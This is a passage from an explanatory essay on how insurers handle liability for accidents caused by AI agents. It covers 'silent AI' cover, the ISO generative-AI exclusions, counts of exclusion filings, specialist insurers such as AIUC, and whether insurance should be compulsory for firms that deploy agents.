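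The actuary Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents are unpredictable and often leave too little evidence to reconstruct what they did. Li thinks these two problems are largely why insurers find the risk hard to price, so the logs matter to them. An insurer that charged less for good records would give deployers a reason to keep them, even though the same records might help a claimant.

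But insurers may reward the wrong precautions. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure deserves some caution because Kenneally has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. Still, an insurer that reused its old cybersecurity questionnaire would probably miss an agent with legitimate but excessive access. An insurer that gave a discount for having a person approve every action would be rewarding a precaution that mostly failed in Anthropic's experiment.

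### What insurers covered in 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so by default they often covered accidents it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the hacking losses that insurers had not meant to cover twenty years ago. Insurers responded to those losses by adding exclusions and then selling separate cyber policies. With AI, they are particularly worried that one error can produce thousands of identical claims, and they have few past losses to help them estimate the cost.

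Many American insurers have prepared AI exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, published optional ones in 2025. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition even when its job is to process orders. With CG 40 47 in its policy, the warehouse firm would probably have to pay for the spoiled stock itself. A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only advertising and similar injuries, so the firm would still be covered.

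Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, reviewed state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the review found no standalone product from the regulated "admitted" market that would restore the excluded cover for building contractors. Large construction companies employ people to watch for such changes, while small ones depend on their brokers.

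These numbers do not measure how many businesses have lost cover. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* points out that an insurer may file a form and not use it yet, or add it only to risky customers' policies. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of the AI exclusions in that analysis, sometimes because the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI. Its presenters expect some insurers to exclude AI altogether and others to keep covering uses that the customer has disclosed and can audit. The second approach would be much better for safety, because a deployer would need good records to keep its cover.

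Some insurers are already adding explicit cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes British insurers doing this while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that CFC, for example, has been adding AI wording to its professional liability, technology and cyber policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures agents. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, it estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in silent cover. AIUC would benefit if businesses bought specialist policies instead, but its estimate suggests that exclusions had not yet removed most of the old cover.

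Businesses seem to want protection. In a survey of 600 business representatives by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, 90% saw a need for generative AI cover and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, Insurance Portal reports. For a small firm with a $5,000 premium, 10% is $500, which would buy little cover against a risk like the warehouse's.

A legislature could make insurance compulsory, as Britain does for self-driving cars. This would protect the neighbour of a firm with only $600,000 in assets, who would otherwise lose $1.4 million even after winning in court. It would also give the insurer a reason to care about the whole loss, while the firm has reason to care only about the part it can pay. But a compulsory policy would be useless if it excluded AI, and if no insurer offered suitable cover at a price small firms could afford, the requirement would effectively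 ban them from using agents. It would be safer to require cover first for agents that control dangerous equipment or large payments, and to set the minimum at a level insurers are willing to sell.
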